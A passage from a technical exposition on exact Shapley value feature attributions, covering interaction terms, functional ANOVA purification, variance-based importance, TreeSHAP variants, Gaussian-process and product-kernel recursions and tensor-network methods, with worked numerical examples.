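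The shares are unequal because part of the change comes from feature 2 alone. Feature 1 is 1 at the reference point, so raising feature 2 from 0 to 2 adds 2 to the product even if feature 1 stays at 1. Raising feature 1 alone adds nothing, because feature 2 is 0. Only the remaining 4, which requires both changes, splits evenly. In general, the two shares differ by $f_{12}(x_1,z_2)-f_{12}(z_1,x_2)$, so halving the change is correct in a baseline game exactly when this difference is zero. If the reference point were the origin, both values would be zero for a product, and each share would be 3.

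For the marginal game, the reference point becomes a random background row, and the share is the average of the baseline shares. With $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for the feature means,

$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_1-X_1)(x_2+X_2)\bigr]=\tfrac{\beta}{2}\bigl[x_1x_2+\mu_2x_1-\mu_1x_2-\mathbb{E}(X_1X_2)\bigr].$$

Since $\mathbb{E}(X_1X_2)=\mu_1\mu_2+\operatorname{Cov}(X_1,X_2)$, feature 1's share is

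$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\bigl[(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2+\mu_2)-\operatorname{Cov}(X_1,X_2)\bigr].$$

The covariance term arises because, when both features are absent, they still vary together as they do in the background data. The game ignores only the dependence between known and absent features. Software that shuffles each column separately also removes the dependence between absent features, so it loses the covariance term.

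The two background rows used earlier, $(1,0,0)$ and $(3,2,2)$, give features 1 and 2 means of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. Feature 1's share of the product is $\tfrac12(1\cdot3-1)=1$, and feature 2's is $\tfrac12(1\cdot5-1)=2$. Adding the additive part's marginal attributions of 2, 2 and 0 gives 3, 4 and 0. These sum to 7, the difference between the prediction of 23 and the background average of 16.

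### Regression with all two-way terms

Summing these shares over all of a feature's partners gives its attribution in a regression that contains every two-way product. The same result appears in the work of van de Wiel, Amestoy and Hoogland (2023), in *Linked shrinkage to improve estimation of interaction effects in regression models*. Their formula, in the notation used here, is

$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)+\tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}\beta_{ij}\bigl[\mu_jx_i-\mathbb{E}(X_iX_j)+x_ix_j-\mu_ix_j\bigr].$$

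Expanding $(x_i-\mu_i)(x_j+\mu_j)-\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,X_j)$ gives each bracket, so the two derivations agree. If all features have mean zero, the bracket reduces to $x_ix_j-\mathbb{E}(X_iX_j)$, and halving the centred product is correct. The sum has one term per partner, so the work for one attribution grows linearly with the number of features.

This speed let the authors estimate the uncertainty in the attributions. Their Bayesian regression produces many plausible sets of coefficients, each with its own attributions. They fitted cholesterol levels for 1,000 participants in a Dutch health study, using 85 interactions and 14 covariates, four of which were random noise they had added. Among 100 other participants, most of the 95% intervals for age excluded zero, while every interval for the noise covariate they plotted included it. The intervals measure uncertainty about the coefficients,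 since the attributions for any one set of coefficients are exact.

Ethnicity had five levels and used four columns of the regression. For such a covariate, the paper sums the attributions of its columns. In a pairwise game, this gives the same answer as treating the columns as a single feature that is either present or absent, because the dividend of a pair inside the group goes entirely to the group either way. With three-way interactions, the two answers can differ. For a logistic or Cox regression, the formula attributes the linear predictor, before it is transformed to a probability or hazard.

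### When halving is right

Functional ANOVA is the best-known way to obtain interaction terms that do split evenly. It writes a function as a sum of main effects and interactions, and makes the sum unique by requiring each term to be orthogonal to every function of a proper subset of its features. Hu and Wang prove that if the features are independent, each feature's marginal attribution is its main effect plus half of every pair term that contains it. For $\beta x_1x_2$ with independent features, the main effect of feature 1 is $\beta\mu_2(x_1-\mu_1)$ and the interaction is $\beta(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2-\mu_2)$. Adding half the interaction to the main effect gives $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2+\mu_2)$, as before.

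Halving works here because the terms are dividends. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) states that, with independent features, the dividends of the game are the functional ANOVA effects.

When features are dependent, the marginal attributions generally no longer equal the functional ANOVA main effects plus half the interaction. Suppose $f(x)=x_1x_2$, where both features are standard normal with correlation 0.5. Either feature alone then predicts part of the product, and functional ANOVA moves that part into the main effects $0.4(x_1^2-1)$ and $0.4(x_2^2-1)$. At the input $(2,0)$, the main effects are 1.2 and −0.4 and the interaction is −1.3. Adding half the interaction to each main effect gives 0.55 and −1.05, but the marginal attributions are both −0.25.

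For dependent features, the terms need a different constraint. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) proposes one called marginal identification, and proves that each resulting term is split equally among its features in the marginal game, whatever the dependence. These terms are the marginal game's dividends, written as functions of the input. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) notes that the same decomposition reduces to functional ANOVA when the features are independent. A pair's term equals the two-feature partial dependence minus both single-feature partial dependences, plus the average prediction.

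Hiabu and colleagues also show why a reader might want these terms as well as their totals. In $f(x)=x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$, with standardised features that have correlation 0.3, feature 1's attribution is $x_1+x_1x_2-0.3$. At $(1,-0.7)$ this is 0 because the main effect contributes 0.4 and half the interaction contributes −0.4. From the total alone, feature 1 would appear to have no effect there.

### One model, several sets of terms

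The reported terms of a pairwise model may depend on little more than how someone wrote it down. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that for any numbers $\alpha$ and $\gamma$,

$$a+bx_1+cx_2+dx_1x_2=(a-d\alpha\gamma)+(b+d\gamma)x_1+(c+d\alpha)x_2+d(x_1-\alpha)(x_2-\gamma).$$

Two ways of writing a model can make the same predictions but have very different main effects. For example, $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ can be rewritten as $(x_1+1)(x_2+1)-1$, which has an interaction term and a constant but no main effects.

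The same happens with features that are either 0 or 1. A model that returns 1 only when both features are 1 can be written as an AND interaction, as two main effects and an OR interaction, or as two smaller main effects and an XOR interaction, where XOR is 1 if exactly one feature is 1. Suppose the four combinations of feature values are equally likely, and the input is $(1,0)$. The table shows the result of centring every term and then halving the interaction.

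| Way of writing the model | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| $x_1+x_2-(x_1$ OR $x_2)$ | 0.375 | −0.625 |
| $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12(x_1$ XOR $x_2)$ | 0.125 | −0.375 |

Each row adds up to −0.25, the prediction of 0 minus the average of 0.25. Only the last row contains the Shapley attributions. These don't depend on how the model is written, because every coalition value comes from the model's outputs, which are identical in all three versions. The result of halving the interaction term does depend on how the model is written, and halving works for XOR because centred XOR has no main effects.

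Lengerich and colleagues' remedy, purification, converts any version into the functional ANOVA form. Their algorithm works on models with piecewise-constant terms, such as tree ensembles, where each pair term is a table of numbers. It subtracts each row's mean and adds it to the main effect of the feature that labels the rows, then does the same with the columns. It repeats these steps until all row and column means are zero, then moves the means of the main effects into the intercept. The predictions stay the same because every amount subtracted from one term is added to another.

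The AND table has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). The row means are 0 and 0.5, and subtracting them gives rows (0, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5). The column means are now −0.25 and 0.25, and subtracting them gives rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), which is a centred XOR with a negative sign. With equal weights, one pass is always enough. For general weights, the number of passes provably grows with the logarithm of the required precision.

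Purification can change the interpretation considerably. The paper fitted boosted trees with up to two levels of splits to California house prices. The raw interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this artefact. The paper also trained models to imitate COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending that US courts have used in bail decisions. The strength of these models' main effects varied substantially with the data distribution used to weight the means.

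The weights also affect whether the purified terms can be halved. If the weights come from the observed joint distribution of dependent features, the result is functional ANOVA under dependence, and halving fails as it did for the correlated product. Halving works with weights that treat the features as independent, but the attributions then belong to a marginal game with independent background features, which lacks the covariance term. For the marginal game on the actual background rows, the terms of Hiabu and colleagues are safer.

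### Variance importance is a pairwise game

Pairwise games also arise from additive models when the question changes from explaining one prediction to ranking features over a whole dataset. Let the value of a coalition be the variance of the sum of its component functions:

$$v(S)=\operatorname{Var}\Bigl(\sum_{j\in S}f_j(X_j)\Bigr)=\sum_{j\in S}\operatorname{Var}(f_j)+2\sum_{\{j,k\}\subseteq S}\operatorname{Cov}(f_j,f_k).$$

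The model has no interactions, but this game has order 2. A single feature's dividend is the variance of its component, and a pair's dividend is twice the covariance. Equal sharing gives each feature its own variance plus its covariances with all the others, which is

$$\phi_j=\operatorname{Cov}(f_j,f).$$

The matrix $A$ for this game is the covariance matrix of the components, and the importances are its row sums. They add up to the variance of the model's output.

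Khorrami Chokami and Rabitti (2024), in *An exact game-theoretic variable importance index for generalized additive models*, obtain the same index by averaging over feature orders, exactly half of which place feature $j$ before feature $i$. The index needs no assumption about dependence between features. It is also the covariance between a feature's marginal attribution and the prediction, because centring a component does not change its covariances. For models with a link function, such as logistic regression, the index divides the variance on the scale where the terms add up.

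The additive version of the running example, with the same two background rows, has the covariance matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&4&-6\\4&4&-6\\-6&-6&9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The importances are 2, 2 and −3. They sum to 1, which is the variance of the predictions 12 and 14. Feature 3's component varies the most, but its importance is negative because it offsets the other two components, and without it the variance would be 16.

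Khorrami Chokami and Rabitti compared the index with p-values, the usual way to decide which terms of an additive model matter. They simulated 1,500 observations of 150 features, of which only four affected the outcome, at four levels of correlation. Keeping the features whose index exceeded 1% of the total variance selected exactly those four at every level. A stricter threshold of 5% missed one or two of them. With uncorrelated features, keeping those with p-values below 0.05 selected all four, but also 20 of the 146 irrelevant ones.

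Three real datasets gave three different pictures:

- In data on 532 women of Pima heritage, the index and the p-values largely agreed about which features predict diabetes. Glucose came first, followed by age and body mass index, whose confidence intervals overlapped.
- For the strength of 1,030 concrete samples, all eight features had p-values below 0.001, but only cement, age, water and blast furnace slag had substantial importance. Dropping the other four had little effect on the predictions.
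- In 16,599 records of elevator control on an F-16 aircraft, the feature with the highest index was not statistically significant. A significant feature, the current roll, had an index close to zero, and removing it left the predictions unchanged.

The p-value and the index disagree in the last two cases because they measure different things. A p-value measures the evidence that an effect exists, and with many observations even a tiny effect can be significant. The index measures how much the fitted component varies with the output.

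The paper also recommends removing features with an index near zero, but this needs more caution than the paper advises. Suppose two components have variances 1 and 4 and covariance −1. The first has an index of $1-1=0$, but removing it raises the variance of the output from 3 to 4 and changes the predictions by an amount with standard deviation 1. In general, deleting a component without refitting the model changes the centred predictions by a mean square of $\operatorname{Var}(f_j)$, whatever its index, so a component is safe to delete when its own variance is small.

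Khorrami Chokami and Rabitti leave models with interactions as an open problem. Equal sharing still applies if a coalition's value is the variance of the sum of all terms that use only its features. The covariance of two terms then enters the value when all their features are present, and it is split equally among those features. For a model with pair terms, this game can have order 4. Its values also depend on how the model is split into terms, so the decomposition must be fixed before the features are ranked this way.

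## Three-way and higher interactions: trees, Gaussian processes and other known structures

The four-evaluation formula fails when three features interact. Adding $x_1x_2x_3$ to the running example gives

$$f(x)=10+2x_1+x_2^2-3x_3+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3.$$

The input is still $(3,2,1)$ and the reference point $(1,0,0)$. The new term is zero unless features 2 and 3 are both present, so only two coalition values change: the value of $\{2,3\}$ rises from 15 to 17, and the prediction rises from 23 to 29. Averaging feature 1's marginal contributions to the empty coalition and its complement $\{2,3\}$ now gives $(4+12)/2=8$, while averaging its contributions to $\{2\}$ and $\{3\}$ gives $(8+4)/2=6$. Neither average equals the Shapley value, which is 22/3 by the full formula.

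Hu and Wang give two exact methods for such models. One uses the model's separate terms, and the other uses only the maximum interaction order $K$. Like the earlier formulas, both cover the baseline and marginal games but not the conditional game.

### When the terms are known

Hu and Wang prove that a feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the terms that contain it. As in the additive case, the game splits into one game per term, and every feature outside a term is a dummy in that term's game. Laberge and Pequignot (2022) prove as a separate lemma in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* that dummies do not affect the other features' attributions. A feature that never changes the value can be deleted from every random order without changing what the others contribute. A three-feature term therefore takes eight evaluations, however many features the model has.

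In the example, $x_1x_2x_3$ has a dividend of 2 for $\{2,3\}$ and $6-2=4$ for all three features. Splitting each dividend equally among its features gives 4/3 to feature 1 and $1+\tfrac43=\tfrac73$ to each of the others. Adding these to the earlier attributions of 6, 8 and −3 gives 22/3, 31/3 and −2/3, which sum to 17, the rise from 12 to 29.

The savings are large even for a model with many terms. A 20-feature model with every possible one-, two- and three-feature term has 1,350 terms. For a baseline game, $20\cdot2+190\cdot4+1140\cdot8=9{,}920$ term evaluations are enough, while full enumeration would take over a million evaluations of the whole model.

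Statisticians call a model of this kind a structured additive regression. Dubé and Marchand (2025) present an exact algorithm for this class, STAR-SHAP, in *Shapley Values of Structured Additive Regression Models*. Its running time grows exponentially with the size of the interactions but doesn't depend on the total number of variables. They note that practitioners rarely use such models with more than pairwise terms, so they also propose a new family of these models, built from kernel methods.

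### When only the order is known

Many models don't expose their terms, so it helps to group a feature's marginal contributions by coalition size. Let $d_m$ be the average contribution of feature $i$ to coalitions of $m$ other features. Feature $i$ is equally likely to be in any position in a random order, so its attribution is the plain average of $d_0,\dots,d_{p-1}$.

A pair dividend $\theta_{ij}$ enters feature $i$'s contribution if $j$ is already present, which has probability $m/(p-1)$. A triple dividend requires two other features to be present, which has probability $m(m-1)/[(p-1)(p-2)]$. In a game of order $K$, the average $d_m$ is therefore a polynomial in $m$ of degree at most $K-1$, so a few of its values determine the mean of all $p$ values.

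Hu and Wang use the smallest and largest coalition sizes, because there are few coalitions of those sizes:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{m=0}^{q}a_m\,(d_m+d_{p-1-m}),\qquad q=\lfloor (K-1)/2\rfloor .$$

The weights $a_m$ solve a small triangular system. For $K=3$ they are $a_1=(p-1)/12$ and $a_0=\tfrac12-a_1$. The same weights work for $K=4$ because the cubic part that a fourth-order game adds cancels when each size is paired with its mirror image.

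With three features, the weights are $a_0=\tfrac13$ and $a_1=\tfrac16$. Feature 1 has $d_0=4$, $d_1=6$ and $d_2=12$, so

$$\phi_1=\tfrac13(4+12)+\tfrac16(6+6)=\tfrac{22}{3}.$$

This small case uses every coalition, so it saves no evaluations. With 20 features and order 3 or 4, computing all the attributions takes 422 coalition values, one for each coalition with at most two features present or at most two absent. Order 5 or 6 takes 2,702 values.

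The weights can be negative. For order 3 or 4, $a_0$ is negative when there are more than seven features, and with 20 features the weights are $-13/12$ and $19/12$. This makes the formula sensitive to errors in the coalition values. If each value is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the error in an attribution is at most $2\varepsilon$ with the ordinary Shapley formula. With the short formula and 20 features, the bound is almost $11\varepsilon$ for order 3 or 4 and about $32\varepsilon$ for order 5 or 6. The short formula is safest for a baseline game or a fixed set of background rows, where the coalition values have no sampling error.

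Hu and Wang's timing test on 10,000 inputs also covered 20 features and higher orders. Their models contained four pair products and a linear term for every feature. The order-4 model added two four-way products, and the order-6 model added those and a six-way product. The times are in seconds, and the ranges cover three strengths of the six-way product.

| Method | 10 features, order 2 | 10 features, order 4 | 10 features, order 6 | 20 features, order 2 | 20 features, order 4 | 20 features, order 6 |
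|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known terms | 0.066 | 0.17 | 0.48–0.52 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Known order | 0.034 | 0.17 | 0.60–0.64 | 0.078 | 0.84 | 5.62–5.85 |
| 25 sampled orders | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58–0.59 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.23–1.32 |
| 100 sampled orders | 2.35 | 2.18 | 2.25–2.39 | 4.61 | 4.60 | 5.01–5.17 |

The ten extra features hardly slowed the method with known terms, because they added only ten linear terms. They made the known-order method about nine times slower at order 6, where it took longer than sampling 100 feature orderings but had no sampling error. If the interaction order is unknown, the paper suggests raising $K$ until the attributions stop changing.

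### Products of any length

Low order is sufficient but not necessary for fast exact attributions. For example, a product of 50 one-feature factors can have interactions of order 50, but its attributions are still easy to compute.

To see why, let each feature arrive at an independent random time between 0 and 1. Every arrival order is then equally likely, as Shapley's rule requires. If feature $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other feature is already present with probability $t$. Now take a term that is a constant $c$ times one factor per feature, and let factor $j$ equal $a_j$ when feature $j$ is present and $b_j$ when it is absent. The arrivals are independent, so the expected product is the product of the expected factors:

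$$\phi_i=c\,(a_i-b_i)\int_0^1\prod_{j\ne i}\bigl[(1-t)\,b_j+t\,a_j\bigr]\,dt .$$

For $x_1x_2x_3$ in the running example, the factors are 3, 2 and 1 when their features are present and 1, 0 and 0 when they are absent. Feature 1 gets $(3-1)\int_0^1 2t\cdot t\,dt=\tfrac43$, as before.

The integrand is a polynomial in $t$ whose degree is at most the number of other features. Gauss–Legendre quadrature takes a weighted sum of the integrand's values at $n$ points, which gives the exact integral for polynomials of degree up to $2n-1$. A product of 50 factors therefore needs 25 points, although there are about $10^{15}$ coalitions.

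Attributions can take much less computation than the decomposition behind them. Hiabu and colleagues say that their decomposition can feasibly be calculated exactly only for low-dimensional structures or ensembles of them. A product of 50 factors can have a non-zero dividend for each of the $2^{50}$ subsets of its factors, far too many to list. The integral gives each feature's total share of these dividends without computing them separately.

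### Decision trees

A decision tree is a sum of such products. Each leaf contributes its value multiplied by one yes-or-no condition for each split on the path from the root. A leaf involves at most as many features as its path has splits, so a tree's depth limits its interaction order. This also holds for a sum of trees. Hu and Wang give the example of an XGBoost model with a maximum depth of 4, which has at most four-way interactions.

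The number of different features on a path limits the order more tightly than depth does, because trees often split on the same feature more than once. In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) trained a model of California house prices with trees up to depth 20, but the data have only eight features, so the order was at most 8. A model of clothing images reached depth 52, with up to 48 different features on one path. The order-$K$ formula would be useless for that model, but TreeSHAP can still explain it by working through the leaves.

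#### The interventional version

Laberge and Pequignot provide the first detailed proof that interventional TreeSHAP computes the marginal game correctly. They take one background row at a time as the reference point $z$ and work out which coalitions lead to each leaf:

1. If some split on the path rejects both the input and the reference point, no coalition reaches the leaf, and it contributes nothing.
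2. If only the input passes a split, the split's feature must be present. If only the reference point passes, the feature must be absent. When both pass, the split has no effect.
3. If the same feature would have to be both present and absent, the leaf again contributes nothing.
4. Otherwise, suppose $r$ features must be present and $s$ must be absent. With leaf value $w$, each feature that must be present gets $\frac{(r-1)!\,s!}{(r+s)!}\,w$, and each feature that must be absent gets $-\frac{r!\,(s-1)!}{(r+s)!}\,w$.

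These shares follow from the product formula with factors of 0 and 1. For example, suppose a small tree outputs 12 if $x_1\le2$. Otherwise, it outputs 16 if $x_2\le1$ and 24 if $x_2>1$. For the usual input and reference point, the leaves contribute as follows.

| Leaf value | Must be present | Must be absent | Share of feature 1 | Share of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | none | 1 | −12 | 0 |
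| 16 | 1 | 2 | 8 | −8 |
| 24 | 1, 2 | none | 12 | 12 |
| Total | | | 8 | 4 |

The total of 12 is the prediction of 24 minus the reference output of 12. A forest's attributions are the sum of its trees' attributions, weighted in the same way as the trees' outputs. The marginal game averages the result over the background rows, so the run time grows in proportion to the number of rows.

#### The path-dependent version

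Instead of background rows, the original TreeSHAP algorithm uses the share of training rows that went down each branch, which is stored in the tree. It follows the input's branch if the split feature is present and takes the weighted average of both branches if it is absent (*Explainable AI for Trees*, 2019). The paper gives a worst-case running time of order $TLD^2$ for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves and maximum depth $D$. Enumerating all coalitions of $p$ features would take time of order $TLp2^p$.

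The algorithm is exact for its own game, which depends on how the trees are built. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes it as an imperfect attempt to estimate the conditional game. The small tree shows how much the layout can matter. Suppose it was trained on eight rows, whose first two features are $(1,0)$ in three rows, $(1,2)$ in one, $(3,0)$ in two and $(3,2)$ in two. A second tree splits on feature 2 first and then on feature 1 in both branches, and makes the same prediction as the first tree for every input. For the input $(3,2,1)$, every game in the table gives the empty coalition a value of 16 and the full coalition a value of 24.

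| Game | Value of {1} | Value of {2} | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, feature 1 at the root | 20 | 18 | 5 | 3 |
| Path-dependent, feature 2 at the root | 19 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Marginal | 19 | 18 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Conditional | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 |

The two trees make the same predictions and have the same training data, but path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks their features in opposite orders. Neither result matches the marginal or conditional attributions. The interventional version gives 4.5 and 3.5 for both trees because it depends only on the model's inputs and outputs.

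In the Python package SHAP, the `feature_perturbation` setting selects the version of TreeSHAP. Anyone who reports TreeSHAP values should state this setting and, for the interventional version, the background data.

#### What Quadrature-TreeSHAP changes

Quadrature-TreeSHAP computes the path-dependent game faster and with less rounding error. In this game each leaf is again a product. A feature's factor when present is 1 if the input passes all the path's splits on that feature, and 0 if it doesn't. When the feature is absent, its factor is the product of the training shares at those splits. In the first tree, the leaf with value 24 has shares of one half at both splits, so it gives feature 1

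$$24\cdot\tfrac12\int_0^1\bigl(\tfrac12+\tfrac12t\bigr)\,dt=9.$$

The other two leaves give it 2 and −6, for a total of 5.

If a path contains at most $d$ different features, $\lceil d/2\rceil$ quadrature points are enough for an exact answer. Wettenstein and colleagues always use eight points, which is exact up to rounding for paths with at most 16 different features. Ten of their twelve benchmark models meet this limit. For paths with more features the rule is an approximation, but in their tests eight points were accurate to the single precision of the software's output.

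A fixed number of points also lets the program handle all leaves in one pass through each tree. In practice, the running time depends on the number of nodes and not separately on depth. On an ordinary processor, the method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP, with a median of 3.84. The largest speedup was on the clothing-image model with 48 features on a path, where the time for 1,000 rows fell from 8.3 to 0.78 seconds. For pairwise interaction values, the speedup ranged from 3.8 to 58 times.

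Another experiment on the clothing images used deeper trees to check whether the attributions still added up to the right total. TreeSHAP became unstable beyond depth 32 because it adds and subtracts very large polynomial coefficients that nearly cancel. Quadrature-TreeSHAP avoids these coefficients and remained stable.

For ordinary attributions, the calculation is algebraically the same as in an earlier method, TreeGrad-Shap. The paper extends it to interactions of any order and adds fast implementations. XGBoost's developers merged the CPU version for the release after 3.2.0. The SHAP package calls XGBoost's code for path-dependent explanations of XGBoost models, so users get the faster method without changing their own code. The method still uses the path-dependent game, so two trees that compute the same function can receive different attributions.

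### Gaussian processes with every interaction

A Gaussian process is a regression model that gives each prediction a mean and a variance. The mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, which measure how similar each training row is to the input. A functional ANOVA Gaussian process has a kernel with a separate product for every subset of features. With 20 features, the model has over a million components and interactions up to order 20.

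Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, define the value of a coalition as the sum of all components that use only its features. Each component is then a dividend, and equal sharing applies directly. Let $z_{rj}$ be the similarity between the input and training row $r$ on feature $j$, $\alpha_r$ the row's weight, and $\sigma_k^2$ the scale that the model assigns to every $k$-feature component. The mean attribution is

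$$\phi_i=\sum_r\alpha_r\,z_{ri}\sum_{q=0}^{p-1}\frac{\sigma_{q+1}^2}{q+1}\,e_q .$$

Here $e_q$ is the sum of all products of $q$ different similarities among the other features, with $e_0=1$. Subsets of the same size have the same scale and the same divisor, so we need only the sum of their products.

Newton's identities, a set of classical formulas, give these totals without listing the subsets. With $P_s$ for the sum of the $s$-th powers of the numbers,

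$$e_q=\tfrac1q\bigl(e_{q-1}P_1-e_{q-2}P_2+e_{q-3}P_3-\cdots\bigr).$$

For the numbers 3 and 5, $P_1=8$ and $P_2=34$. Hence $e_1=8$ and $e_2=\tfrac12(8\cdot8-34)=15$, which is $3\cdot5$.

For example, suppose a model has one training row, its weight and all scales are 1, and the row's three similarities are 2, 3 and 5. Feature 1's Shapley value is $2\,(1+\tfrac82+\tfrac{15}{3})=20$, and the same steps give 23.5 and 27.5 for features 2 and 3. The three values add up to 71, which is the sum of all components, $(1+2)(1+3)(1+5)=72$, minus the constant component of 1.

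According to the paper, explaining one prediction takes time on the order of $np^2$ for $n$ training rows. Recomputing the totals from scratch for every feature would add another factor of $p$, but this can be avoided by removing feature $i$ from the existing totals. The removal takes only about $p$ steps, because $e_q$ without the feature equals $e_q$ with it, minus $z_{ri}$ times $e_{q-1}$ without it.

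Mohammadi and colleagues compared their recursive algorithm with direct summation over subsets on synthetic data with 500 rows. At 12 features, the recursion took 0.33 seconds and direct summation took 1.35. At 22 features, the recursion took 0.62 seconds and direct summation took over 2,600, even though the latter computed only the means and not the variances. At 25 features, direct summation didn't finish within five hours, while the recursion handled 100 features in a few seconds.

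This game is the marginal game when the background features are independent. The model's construction makes every component average to zero over each of its features, so averaging removes any component with an absent feature and leaves exactly those whose features are all in the coalition. If the background features are correlated, the marginal attributions generally differ from the recursion's results, because they include covariances like the one in the formula for a product term.

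The function learned by a Gaussian process is uncertain, so its attributions are uncertain too. A second recursion gives their exact variances. In a model of the energy use of 768 buildings, two features had similar mean attributions for one building, but one attribution had a much larger variance and was therefore less reliable, which the means alone don't show.

The recursion is also used to rank features over a whole dataset. The components are uncorrelated under the model's assumptions, so each component's variance is a dividend, which is split equally among its features. This avoids the covariances that complicate variance-based importance for models with dependent terms.

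### Ordinary product kernels

Many kernel models have no explicit components. The radial basis function kernel, a common choice in support vector machines, measures similarity by $\exp(-\sum_j(x_j-x'_j)^2/2\sigma^2)$. The kernel is a product with one factor per feature, so each prediction is again a sum of products, with one product per training row.

Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Computing Exact Shapley Values in Polynomial Time for Product-Kernel Methods*, use a similar recursion for these models. They treat a feature as absent by dropping its factor from the kernel, which is the same as setting the factor to 1. The attributions then add up to the prediction minus the sum of the training weights.

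Their game avoids estimating averages, but its starting point can be hard to interpret. A factor of 1 means the input matches the training row exactly on that feature, and no input can match several different values. Suppose a one-feature model has training rows at 0 and 1, each with weight 1. The game starts at 2, but every prediction is below 2. Attributions in this game therefore don't measure changes from a typical prediction.

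The arrival-time integral is an alternative. For a baseline game, an absent feature's factor is its kernel value at the reference point, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged. Repeating the calculation for each background row gives the marginal game. Both calculations take polynomial time, so users who want a more familiar comparison can still get exact attributions.

### Tensor networks

Tensor networks extend the product idea to models that would otherwise need very many products. A tensor is an array with any number of dimensions. If every feature has a finite set of values, one huge tensor can store the model's output for every combination. A tensor network replaces this tensor with many small arrays. The simplest kind, a tensor train, has one matrix for each value of each feature, and multiplying the matrices for an input's feature values in order gives the prediction.

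The size of the matrices, and not the interaction order, determines the cost. An additive model fits into two-by-two matrices however many features it has, because

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&f_1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&f_2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&f_1+f_2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A tensor train can represent a single product of all the features with one-by-one matrices, even though the product's interaction order can be as high as the number of features. The arrival-time integral also works for tensor trains, with matrices replacing the factors $a_j$ and $b_j$.

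*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) gives an exact algorithm for the marginal game on any tensor network. For tensor trains, it takes polynomial time, and with enough parallel processors the time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. The background distribution must also be a tensor train, which still allows dependence between features. The paper shows that decision trees, tree ensembles, linear models and linear recurrent networks can all be converted to tensor trains.

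In a binarized neural network, all weights and activations are −1 or 1. Exact Shapley attributions for these networks can be computed in polynomial time if the number of units per layer has a fixed limit. The problem remains hard if only the number of layers is limited, so a narrow, deep network can be easier to explain exactly than a wide, shallow one.

Most neural networks don't have a small tensor form. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) fits a tensor network to the model near the input and explains this surrogate instead. The method, TN-SHAP, evaluates the surrogate $2p$ times, with feature $i$ on and off at each of $p$ settings of the other features. Solving a linear system then gives the feature's total marginal contribution at each coalition size, and the sum of these totals, weighted by Shapley's weights, is its attribution.

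The attributions are exact for the surrogate. If all the surrogate's coalition values are within $\varepsilon$ of the original model's, its attributions are within $2\varepsilon$ of the original model's. In practice, $\varepsilon$ is hard to know because it is the largest error over all $2^p$ coalitions. A good fit on nearby data points does not guarantee a small $\varepsilon$.

Heidari and colleagues tested TN-SHAP on a neural network that predicts the progression of diabetes. They measured agreement with exact enumeration by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. TN-SHAP's attributions scored 0.994 and took 2.8 milliseconds per prediction, or 68 milliseconds when a share of the fitting time is included. KernelSHAP-IQ, a sampling method, scored 0.990 with 100 model calls and took 87.5 milliseconds. TN-SHAP's score fell to 0.637 for pairwise interactions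 and 0.143 for three-way interactions. Accurate attributions are therefore weak evidence that a surrogate has captured the model's interactions.

The table compares the exact methods for $p$ features. The last row is exact only for the surrogate.

| Model class | Structure used | Game | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known terms, including structured additive regression | Few features in each term | Baseline or marginal | $2^k$ coalition values for a term with $k$ features |
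| Unknown terms, known maximum order | $d_m$ follows a low-degree polynomial | Baseline or marginal | About $p^2$ coalition values for order 3 or 4, $p^3/3$ for order 5 or 6 |
| Tree ensemble, interventional | Each leaf is a product of conditions | Marginal | At most of order leaves × depth, for each tree and background row |
| Tree ensemble, path-dependent | Each leaf is a product of conditions or training shares | Specific to the layout of the trees | Of order leaves × depth² per tree, or nodes × 8 with quadrature |
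| Functional ANOVA Gaussian process | Components of equal size share a scale | Sum of the coalition's components; marginal if the background features are independent | Of order $np^2$ for $n$ training rows |
| Product-kernel model | One kernel factor per feature | Absent features have a kernel factor of 1 | Polynomial in $p$, linear in the number of training rows |
| Tensor train | A chain of small matrices | Marginal, with a tensor train as the background distribution | Polynomial in $p$ and the matrix size |
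| Other models, through TN-SHAP | A tensor network fitted near the input | The surrogate's own game | Fitting, then $2p$ surrogate evaluations per feature |

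## Choices that keep or break the closed forms: output scale, reference point, correlated features

Every exact method so far computes the attributions of a particular game. Defining that game requires choosing which output to explain, what to compare it with, and how to treat dependence between features. The output scale and the treatment of dependence can introduce interactions into the game even when the model is additive. Changing the reference point leaves the formulas intact but can reverse the sign of an attribution.

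### Log-odds, probabilities and labels

Logistic regression adds up its terms to get a score $s$, which is the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ of the predicted probability $p$, so $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose the reference point has a score of −2, feature 1 adds 2 and feature 2 adds 3. The table shows the baseline game for three outputs of this model, where the label is 1 if the score is at least 0.

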